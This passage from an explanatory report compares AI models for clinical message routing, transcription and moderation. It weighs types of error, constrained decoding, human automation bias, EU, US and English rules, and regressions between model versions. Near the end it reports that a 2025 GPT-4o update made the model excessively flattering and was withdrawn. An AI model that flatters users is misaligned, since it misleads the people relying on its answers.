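Developers usually accept more misses when they expect people to ignore a checker that raises too many false alarms. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes an automatic reviewer that comments on programmers' work. Its developers cared more about making correct comments than about catching every problem, because they wanted programmers to trust it. When they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet both to find problems and to check them, 51.6% of the comments were valid. They got a higher share of valid comments from Llama models they had trained for the job, and used those instead.

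The developers of a Polish content filter made a similar decision by changing how readily their model flags text. According to *Bielik Guard* (2026), the new setting catches 4 to 15 percentage points fewer harmful texts in a test of almost entirely crime-related content. In return, the filter wrongly flags 0.63% to 0.73% of harmless prompts from real users, compared with 4.70% for a rival filter.

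False alarms matter even more when the aim is to measure how much content breaks a platform's rules. When violations are rare, as the hospital's serious errors were, false alarms can outnumber them, whereas missing a fifth of the violations lowers the count by only a fifth. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore adjusted its prompt to produce as few false alarms as possible while keeping the share of violations caught above a set minimum.

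Patients' messages call for the opposite priority. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested tools for spotting dangerous situations in text messages from people on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers required a tool working alone to catch at least 80% of the hazards and correctly pass at least 80% of the other messages. No single tool met that standard, and neither did any of 217 combinations or 156 two-stage arrangements. Two set-ups caught enough hazards to be useful if a clinician reads every alert:

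| Result per 1,000 messages | Sensitive first screen | Alert when two or more tools agree |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught | 85.5% | 93.9% |
| Hazards missed | 12 | 5 |
| Alerts for a clinician to read | 729 | 878 |

The second set-up finds 7 more hazards than the first but requires reading 149 more messages, or about 21 per hazard. Reading the remaining 122 messages would find the last 5 hazards, at about 24 messages each. A clinic that considers the second set-up worth the extra reading should therefore consider having clinicians read every message, and using the tools only to decide which to read first.

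Sometimes one model is better on both measures. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-checking system whose developers compared versions of a small model by the share of problem items each missed and the share of items each could pass without human review. The version they deployed missed 8.7% and passed 46.9%, while the original model missed 9.7% and passed 10.8%.

Accuracy alone would have been a less reliable guide for another moderation system. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) compares ways of giving a model information from past cases. One method, called "global compact", made the model better at identifying the type of risk but slightly worse at detecting risk at all. It raised the share of items placed in exactly the right category from 46.7% to 69.4%, but also raised the number of risky items missed from about 40 to about 50 out of 934. Another method,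 which retrieves material for each item, reached 82.1% accuracy and missed only about 11.

### Transcribing cancer meetings

Researchers and hospital doctors in Hull, in northern England, built a system to transcribe the meetings where specialists discuss breast cancer patients. They wanted it to run on one small computer so that recordings would never leave the hospital. In *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026) explain how they chose its models.

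The usual measure for speech transcription is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words added + words left out + words replaced) / words actually spoken

Every word counts equally, so writing "a" for "the" is penalised as much as confusing hypothyroidism with hyperthyroidism. The researchers therefore also measured the share of important clinical phrases that each program preserved. The results below come from 10 artificial meetings, each with 127 versions containing noise, echoes and other disturbances.

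| Program | Word error rate | Three worst word error rates | Clinical phrases preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 0.37 | 1.19, 0.98, 0.96 | 52% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.39 | 3.03, 2.44, 2.05 | 56% |
| WhisperX | 0.41 | 3.97, 3.56, 1.94 | 60% |

Dhiman and colleagues chose Whisper large-v3 over Parakeet, although Parakeet made fewer word errors. They rejected WhisperX, which preserved the most clinical phrases, because it made the most word errors and relies on an older version of Whisper.

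Their choice is reasonable, but Whisper's worst transcripts were much worse than Parakeet's. A word error rate above 1 means that a program made more errors than there were words, which can happen when it repeats itself. The researchers reduced the repetition by removing silences and adjusting Whisper's settings. However, they chose the new settings by word error rate, the measure they had just decided was inadequate. On two recordings of hospital staff re-enacting real discussions, the word error rate fell from 0.62 to 0.49 on one and from 0.27 to 0.21 on the other. The share of clinical terms preserved, which was their reason for choosing Whisper, also fell, from 31% to 28% and from 63% to 58%.

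The researchers needed a second model to extract each patient's case from the transcript. They chose MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, over the larger Palmyra-Med because Palmyra-Med left out content from longer discussions. They judged this by reading the outputs and did not count omissions. They also had to compress Palmyra-Med much more heavily to fit it on the computer, which put it at a disadvantage.

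Their comparison of MedGemma with ChatGPT-5.2 has the same weakness as the "always met" judge. The models had to select which of 66 treatments each of six patients should receive, and the right answer was usually no. MedGemma got 83.6% of the answers right and ChatGPT-5.2 got 80.8%, but a model that rejected every treatment would have scored close to 90%. MedGemma found 32% of the treatments that the specialists had chosen, against 14% for ChatGPT-5.2, when "not enough information" was counted as a no. If it is counted as a yes, ChatGPT-5.2 leads by 91% to 83%.

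### Translation and meeting notes

Published studies of translation compare systems by type of error, but they don't record a developer choosing the less accurate system because its errors were safer. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), the rankings by overall quality and by type of error agree. DeepL produced the best translations, followed by Systran and then eTranslation, which came last largely because it was the only system that invented content.

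A hospital might still need to choose differently for each language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* compares AI with professional translators on patients' take-home instructions. In Spanish, 7% of sections had errors that could affect a patient's care, whether AI or professionals translated them. In Somali, the figure was 92% for AI and 13% for professionals. An average over several languages would overstate the risk of using AI for Spanish and greatly understate it for Somali.

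For meeting summaries, *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) recommends a model according to the error that matters most. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest average accuracy, but its lead was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.1 left out less, and that difference was statistically significant, so the researchers prefer it for users who mainly need complete summaries.

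### Directing patients to a specialty

When models are almost equally accurate, the choice may depend on other requirements. In the rare-disease test by Song and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 chose an acceptable specialty most often, 71.4% of the time. The researchers nevertheless suggest Qwen3-235B-Instruct (69.6%) for hospitals that must keep patient data on their own computers, and GPT-5.1 (69.5%) for those that need an immediate answer.

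The difference between those two models is less than one patient in the test, and Song and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the correct specialties could account for it. Privacy is a sound reason to prefer Qwen3, because a hospital can run an open-weight model itself. GPT-5.1 took 3.4 seconds per case and Qwen3 took 40.5, but the researchers used both through online services, so the figures do not show how fast Qwen3 would be on a hospital's own machines.

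Practical requirements can also leave only poor candidates. *AnesTRACE* (2026), a test of decisions during anaesthesia, names Qwen3.5-9B as the most practical starting point among the general-purpose models that a hospital could run itself. But the model had a safety error rate of 61.9% on the hardest level of the test, and the researchers consider it far from ready for patients.

Department names do not appear to have decided the choice between models in any published case from 2025 or 2026. Song and colleagues studied the task closest to the hospital's, but they counted all wrong answers equally. Their results therefore can't show whether Qwen3 or GPT-5.1 would more often send a patient somewhere nobody could help them.

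## Can the serious error be removed without changing the model?

Most of Model A's serious errors are department names that the hospital's software could look up and reject. Only *residual errors*, the ones that still reach the user after any checks, filters and human review, affect patients. A hospital should therefore compare complete systems, including the model, its safeguards and the staff who handle what the safeguards catch. If it compares the models alone, it may reject one whose main fault is easy to fix.

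### Two safeguards for Models A and B

A *directory check* looks up each name after the model has answered and passes the message to a clerk if the name is not on the list. *Constrained output* lets the model write only the names of listed departments. Suppose that, under constrained output, half of the messages that would have been given an off-list name go to the right department, and the other half go to departments that can't act on them. In the table, handing a message to a clerk counts the same as a minor error, and *k* is again the weight of a serious error.

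| System | Right | Minor errors | Serious errors | Handed to staff | Cost if *k* = 5 | Cost if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 930 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 190 | 340 |
| B alone | 900 | 92 | 8 | 0 | 132 | 172 |
| A with directory check | 930 | 40 | 6 | 24 | 94 | 124 |
| B with directory check | 900 | 92 | 6 | 2 | 124 | 154 |
| A with constrained output | 942 | 40 | 18 | 0 | 130 | 220 |
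| B with constrained output | 901 | 92 | 7 | 0 | 127 | 162 |

With the directory check, each model is left with 6 serious errors, so *k* no longer affects the choice. A makes 52 fewer minor errors but hands over 22 more messages, so it is better unless one handover is worse than 52/22, or about 2.4, minor errors. A handover takes a clerk about as much work to read and redirect as a minor error takes a neighbouring department to forward, so A will usually be the better choice.

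With constrained output, A still makes 18 serious errors and B makes 7. The break-even ratio is then 52/11, so B is better if a serious error is more than about 4.7 times as bad as a minor one. The ratio depends heavily on how many of the off-list cases become correct. If nine in ten did, it would be about 24, and if one in ten did, it would be 2.6. Both are possible, since in the test by Karacan and colleagues, nearly all of Qwen's invented headings stood for the right section, but few of Mistral's did.

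For either model, the directory check is the better safeguard if a serious error is more than twice as bad as a handover. It works only if staff read the messages handed to them, which they did not do with the orders in Spokane's "unknown queue".

### How constrained output works

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained output sets the probability of every token that can't lead to a permitted answer to zero, then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

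new probability of a permitted token = old probability / Z

Here Z is the combined probability of all the permitted tokens at that step.

The message from the patient whose right hand went numb belongs in neurology. In this invented example, each word is one token. The model gives "Hand" a probability of 60% as the first word and "Neurology" 30%. After "Hand", it gives "Sensation" 80%, "Surgery" 10% and other words 10%. Hand Surgery is the only department in the directory that begins with "Hand".

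| Answer | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Hand Sensation Unit | 48% | 0% |
| Other invented names beginning with "Hand" | 6% | 0% |
| Hand Surgery | 6% | 60% |
| Neurology | 30% | 30% |
| Other real departments | 10% | 10% |

"Hand" is a permitted first word, so nothing changes at the first step. At the second step, "Surgery" is the only permitted word, so its probability rises to 100%. The message will probably go to the hand surgeons, although the model originally gave neurology five times the probability of hand surgery.

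*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that the constraint never makes the correct answer less likely, provided that the instructions stay the same and the list includes that answer. The example is consistent with this, since neurology stays at 30%. But the proof doesn't cover which wrong answers become more likely, and here the constraint has replaced the invented name with a real but wrong department that will pass every automatic check.

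Constrained output can therefore turn a visible error into a hidden one. It reduces A's serious errors from 30 to 18, but triples the number sent to a real department, from 6 to 18. This is an improvement if the hospital's software silently sets aside unknown names, but makes things worse if the software alerts a clerk to them. A developer who can see the model's probabilities can avoid some of the harm by comparing complete names instead of single words, which in this example would favour neurology by 30% to 6%.

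### Valid answers that are still wrong

Tests of constrained output also show that constraints correct the format of an answer but not always its content. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five small models 14 tasks that required a fixed format. Without constraints, between 79% and 100% of answers fitted the format, depending on the model. With constraints, every answer did, but some of the content was still wrong. One task called for a web search and an email, and Qwen3-0.6B requested only the search, with or without the constraint. Llama 3.2 1B requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Models can also pick the wrong item from a list of permitted values, as happened in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026).

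In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three small models on five simple tasks and found that enforcing a format hid more errors. The share of answers in a valid format rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of answers that were validly formatted and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

In another of Ray's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether the instructions specified the format or software enforced it, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% with instructions alone to 48% with enforcement. Almost all the failures were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

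The calendar result is puzzling, because a constraint should have little to remove from answers that are already valid. The drop probably came from another difference between the two set-ups, such as the instructions or the exact layout the software imposed. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most earlier reports that constraints reduce accuracy to such differences. When they kept the instructions and format the same, constraints raised the accuracy of six Qwen models on a letter puzzle by about 3 to 6 percentage points. A hospital should therefore test its router with the constraint switched on, since the results may differ from those without it.

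A constraint also guarantees an error when no listed department is right, as when a patient writes to the wrong hospital. The list can include an option such as "none of these", but models often fail to choose it when they should. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan et al., 2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions and gave 17 models a way to decline. On difficult real cases with three wrong answers, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time. It chose "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time when those were offered instead. A router's list should therefore probably say "no matching department" rather than "ask a clerk", and the hospital's test should include some messages that fit no listed department.

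### Better source material

A model may misdirect a message because it lacks information that the hospital could supply, such as which clinic deals with sudden numbness. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much extra information helps. The study put 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models under six conditions. A radiologist had marked the options that could cause significant harm or delay if someone acted on them, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

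| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Share of errors that were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| Clean evidence plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Passages from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| As many passages as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |

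The "clean evidence" was an explanation, typically about 30 words long, by a radiologist who knew the correct answer. Wind and colleagues treat the improvement it produced as an upper limit, because a hospital could write such a note for an incoming message only if it already knew where the message should go. A hospital could search a radiology reference site, but this achieved only a small part of the improvement.

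Extra information mostly reduced the number of errors and left the remaining ones about as dangerous as before. Of the two kinds of search, the multi-step one was more accurate but led to slightly more high-risk errors, a small conflict like the one between A and B. The exact rates depend on who marked the options, since a second radiologist agreed with the first on whether an option was high-risk only 60% of the time.

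Wind and colleagues conclude that these conditions affect safety more than the choice of model does. The conditions accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and model family for 8%. But two of the six conditions nearly gave the models the answer, which inflates the 45% figure. When models were given no evidence, accuracy differed between families by about 18 percentage points, whereas a single search raised average accuracy by only 2.5 points. For a hospital that can't write clean evidence, the choice of model may well matter more.

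The same source can also affect two models in opposite ways. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, compared models' urgency ratings with those of nurses for 353 children's emergency visits. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model they had trained further on the hospital's records. They then added passages from the official triage handbook.

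| Model | Disagreement with nurses | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 7% | 50% |
| GPT-4o with handbook | 48% | 10% | 38% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 13% | 13% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B with handbook | 66% | 5% | 61% |

The handbook made GPT-4o more accurate but increased its under-triage. It also reduced the Qwen model's under-triage while making that model much less accurate. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have misjudged the effect on patients in both cases. Changes to a model's instructions need the same scrutiny, because the prompt that made Ren's midwifery assistant more helpful also led to more harmful answers.

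### Passing difficult cases to a second model

A second model can correct some of the first one's errors even if it is worse overall. In *L2D-Clinical*, Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) had two models decide whether sentences from medical reports described a harmful reaction to a drug. BioBERT, a small model trained on biomedical text, was more accurate overall but found only 88% of the reactions. GPT-5-nano found 95% but raised many more false alarms. A simple statistical program used BioBERT's uncertainty and the wording of each sentence to estimate when BioBERT was likely to be wrong, and passed those sentences to GPT-5-nano. The error counts below are calculated from the published accuracies.

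| System | Errors on 500 sentences | Sentences passed to GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano alone | 83 | 500 |
| BioBERT alone | 26 | 0 |
| BioBERT, passing on any case below 95% confidence | 23 | 11 |
| BioBERT with the statistical program | 21 | 35 |
| Perfect choice between the two models | 16 | 10 |

The program removed 5 of BioBERT's 26 errors, only 2 more than a plain confidence threshold did. Even a perfect program would have left 16, because both models got those sentences wrong. (Kondadadi and Ortega's own breakdown lists 36 remaining errors, which doesn't fit their accuracy figure, but in that list too about half had defeated both models.)

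In a second task, classifying treatment outcomes, the same method made 4 errors in 279 cases, compared with 9 for the better model alone. The test used only cases where two other language models agreed on the answer, and it treated that answer as correct, so it left out many ambiguous cases.

Some of A's failures are easier to spot, because an off-list name is always wrong. The hospital could send those 24 messages to B instead of to a clerk. Suppose B gets 16 of them right, sends 5 to a neighbouring department and 2 to a department that can't help, and gives an off-list name for the last one, which then goes to a clerk. Compared with using clerks for all 24, this saves 23 handovers but adds 5 minor errors and 2 hidden serious ones. If a handover is as bad as a minor error, sending the messages to B is worthwhile only if a serious error is less than 9 times as bad as a minor one.

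### Agreement between models

The hospital could also run both models on every message and pass it to a clerk whenever they disagree. Each model sends 6 messages to a wrong valid department. The clerk will see all of these errors if the two models make them on different messages, but none if both send the same 6 messages to the same wrong departments. The clerk would read between about 50 and 170 messages per thousand, depending on how often the models' other errors coincide.

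The value of a second model therefore depends on how often both models fail on the same message. Madhyastha (2025), in *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, compared the errors of 17 models and found that the overlap varied substantially between pairs of models and between tasks, so a hospital has to measure the overlap on its own messages rather than rely on a general figure.

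In the radiology test, strong models often made the same errors. Wind and colleagues formed four groups of three models and took the majority answer. When the models had only the question, all three gave the same wrong answer 5.9% of the time, accounting for about a third of the majority's errors. On average, the groups were no safer than their best member. On one question, 33 of the 34 models in the full test chose a high-risk answer, so neither replacing the model nor adding another would have helped much.

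The consistency of a model's repeated answers is no better as a warning. Wind and colleagues asked each question repeatedly and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 100. With no extra evidence, the average score was 95 for correct answers and 88 for high-risk errors. A threshold that caught most of the high-risk errors would also have sent many correct answers for review.

Voting can make the more dangerous kind of error more common. Aljohani and colleagues made three "agents" from their trained Qwen model by giving it three sets of instructions. One agent was told to avoid under-triage, one to follow the guidelines strictly and one to estimate the resources a patient would need.

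| System | Disagreement with nurses | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 25.9% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| Three agents, one vote | 33.2% | 25.0% | 8.2% |
| Three agents, discussion and then a vote | 43.8% | 16.8% | 27.0% |

The single vote raised the number of under-triaged children from 47 to 88, even though ties went to the more urgent rating. The other two agents could outvote the cautious one, which may explain part of the increase. Adding a fourth agent, told to watch for abnormal vital signs, did not change the single vote's result. All the agents were the same model, with the same gaps in knowledge, so this is a weak test of combining different models. The nurses' ratings were also imperfect. In a first check of 100 cases, doctors agreed with 74 of them.

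### What human reviewers miss

Many developers rely on a person to catch what the software misses, but *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly, makes this less dependable. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

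Training doctors to use AI does not prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the advice. The doctors who received the flawed version scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. That average includes the three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large.

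Warnings can help somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. Some of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). But the signal would turn green for a wrong answer that all three models accepted, and such shared errors were common in the radiology test.

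Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring but narrower. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classification program could barely tell their notes from those of doctors who hadn't used the chatbot. The specialists were evidently not copying on a large scale, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

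Reviewers also miss errors in draft replies to patients. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 draft replies, four of which contained a factual error or a harmful omission. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors properly, and they sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

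In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, doctors reviewing planted errors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but language models were worse at detecting omissions. The models scored pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. They gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when it contained something false, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it left something out. Guessing would achieve 50%. The best remedy was to have the model list the facts from the consultation and look for each one in the note, which found 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

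None of these studies involved directing messages, and their planted errors were far more common than errors would be at the hospital. Still, suppose a clerk has to approve each department Model A chooses and notices a third of the choices that are valid but wrong, about the same share as the doctors in the simulation. The clerk would read 1,000 messages to catch 2 serious errors. With a directory check, the clerk would read 24 messages, knowing that each needs a new department.

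The clerk should see those 24 messages without the model's answer, because "Hand Sensation Unit" might suggest hand surgery. Showing the model's reasons as well wouldn't reliably help. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

### Errors that still justify changing the model

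A hospital has good reason to change models when another model makes fewer of the errors that its safeguards can't catch. For a message router, the main example is sending a message to a valid but wrong department whose staff wouldn't recognise the mistake. A and B each make 6 such errors, so these errors give the hospital no reason to prefer B.

Suppose, however, that A's 30 serious errors had been 18 off-list names and 12 wrong valid departments. A would still have had 93% accuracy and 30 serious errors in the original test. A directory check would hand over 18 of A's messages and leave 12 serious errors, compared with 2 handovers and 6 serious errors for B. If a handover is as bad as a minor error, B would then be the better choice whenever a serious error is more than 6 times as bad as a minor one.

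In roles where the model writes advice or summaries, harmful omissions are often a reason to change models, because neither people nor judge models catch them reliably. Too many handovers to staff can also be a reason. A hands over 24 unclear messages per thousand, so if staff can deal with only 10, the other 14 will wait unread.

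## What do regulators ask for, and when must the choice be made again?

Once a hospital has chosen a model and its safeguards, it may have to justify the choice to a regulator. The European Union, the United States and England all have rules that could apply to a message router. None of these rules sets a maximum error rate, so the developer or the hospital has to propose one and defend it. The table shows whether each set of rules calls for evidence on accuracy, severity of harm, or both.

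| Rules | Accuracy | Severity of harm | Would they apply to a message router? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes | Yes | Only if it sorts emergencies or is a medical device |
| US guidance on decision support | No requirement | No requirement | It helps to settle whether the router is a medical device |
| US guidance on planned changes | Yes | Yes | Only if the router is a medical device |
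| England's DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Not as a separate figure | Yes | Almost certainly |

### The European Union

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider (the organisation that develops the system) must state the level of accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

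*Article 9*, in the same edition, requires the provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, where risk includes severity, as it does in ISO 14971. The provider must then judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set in advance.

Model A's provider could meet the duty to declare accuracy with a single figure, 93%, which doesn't show that A addresses 24 messages per thousand to departments that don't exist. The duty on risk is harder to satisfy because each hazard must be judged separately. A provider can't offset lost messages with faster delivery of others, as a single weighted score would allow. The Act leaves the threshold to the provider, and a suitable one might be 95% confidence that the router makes fewer than 10 serious errors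 per thousand messages.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have little official help in deciding what level of accuracy is appropriate.

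Whether the Act would cover the hospital's router depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples for Annex III, and its high-risk examples include software that prioritises patients in an emergency department and a chatbot that assesses how urgently people in a mental health crisis need help. Software that schedules medical appointments, or that only names the person who should assess an application for benefits, is not high-risk. A router that picks a department for routine messages looks more like the appointment software. If it also moved urgent messages to the front of the queue, it would look more like emergency triage. Routine and urgent messages are hard to separate in practice, because some patients describe a stroke in an ordinary message.

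A hospital can't easily avoid the duties by putting the urgent part in a separate module. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), one high-risk module makes the whole system high-risk, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's commentary *Life Sciences and Healthcare*.

A router can also be high-risk if it is a medical device that the law requires an outside body to assess, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A router that works out a likely diagnosis before choosing a department is more likely to qualify than one that matches messages to descriptions of departments. The details may change, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would alter how the Act lists medical-device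 law.

High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the language model could well count as a significant change, so a hospital might keep an older, less safe model to put off complying.

### The United States

In the United States, the main question is whether the router is a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration, explains when software that supports clinical decisions is not one. The software must meet four criteria:

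- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A router that sends messages straight to inboxes gives no recommendation to a health professional, so it doesn't fit this exemption. Having a clerk approve each choice wouldn't help, because the FDA counts people as health professionals only if they have a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care. However, software without a medical purpose is not a medical device, and US law also exempts administrative software, such as programs that manage appointments. The FDA may therefore have no authority over a router that only delivers messages, but it probably does over one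 that infers urgency from symptoms.

If a nurse reviewed the router's choices, it would also matter whether only one department was appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA will no longer enforce the device rules for software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A router names one department, but for some messages two would do equally well.

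The FDA has separate guidance on planned changes to AI that is a medical device, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, reissued in August 2025. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, the pass marks it proposes for those tests, and the benefits and risks. The FDA decides whether the pass marks are good enough. If it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

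Such a plan could let a router's manufacturer install a new version of the same model if it made no more serious errors than the old one on a fixed test. A switch to another company's model would be harder to cover, because the manufacturer has to describe each change specifically enough to test it.

### England

England's standards for health software focus on harm to patients. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to organisations that use the software. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must manage clinical risks, appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents. These include a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients and rates how severe and how likely each harm is. The standards don't require a figure for overall accuracy, and manufacturers set their own criteria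 for acceptable risk.

Both standards would almost certainly apply to a hospital's message router, even one that handles only routine messages, because they cover health software whether or not it is a medical device. Official descriptions differ on how binding the standards are. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is a legal requirement. The national review, which is more detailed, says health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to impose a duty to comply, including on software suppliers.

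The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England acknowledges that they don't adequately address the risks of AI. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

### Better accuracy with new errors

A hospital's test results apply only to the model version it tested. A *regression* is a case that an older version got right and a newer one gets wrong. A new version can have many regressions and still be more accurate if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

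Suppose the hospital uses Model B without a directory check, and B's provider releases a new version. The table below compares invented results for the two versions on the same 1,000 messages.

| Old version's result | New version right | New version minor error | New version serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 870 | 22 | 8 | 900 |
| Minor error | 56 | 34 | 2 | 92 |
| Serious error | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
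| Total | 930 | 58 | 12 | 1,000 |

The new version raises accuracy from 90% to 93%. It corrects 60 of the old version's errors and makes 30 new ones, and in 8 of those 30 the message reaches nobody who can act on it. Serious errors rise from 8 to 12, and only 2 of the 12 are on messages that the old version also got seriously wrong. Staff who had learned what kinds of message the old version lost would now be watching for the wrong kinds.

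The break-even ratio is 34/4, or 8.5, so the new version is worse if a serious error is more than 8.5 times as bad as a minor one. The evidence that it makes more serious errors is weak, though. Only the new version made a serious error on 10 messages, and only the old version did on 6, which gives a p-value of 0.45. The hospital should still read the 10 messages, because they may share a cause that a change to the instructions could fix.

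Accuracy figures alone reveal little about regressions. If the old version gets a share *x* of cases right and the new one a share *y*, the share of cases that regress must lie in this range:

max(0, x − y) ≤ regressions ≤ min(x, 1 − y)

If the old model is 90% accurate and the new one 93%, the new model could have anywhere from 0 to 70 regressions per thousand messages, meaning messages it gets wrong that the old model got right. Finding the 30 regressions requires comparing the two models' results message by message.

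Researchers studied the problem before large language models were common. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate update can make a system's users perform worse, because they have learned when to trust the old version. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) measured regressions in image recognition by the *negative flip rate*, the share of all cases that change from right to wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie and colleagues, 2021) used the same measure and found regressions across a standard set of language tasks.

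Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, although the model's name stayed the same.

A developer's own tests can miss a regression. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results of standard tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

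Two 2026 comparisons described earlier involve successive models from the same company. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points below that of its predecessor, o4-mini, so at least 4.6% of the questions, about 200, must have regressed. GPT-5-mini probably abstained on many of these. When both models were told to guess, the totals are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 20.2% of the questions regressing.

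In Ren's midwifery test, the newer Gemma 4 was safer than Gemma 3n but conveyed fewer key facts, so nurses whose clinic upgraded could reasonably complain that the answers had become less useful.

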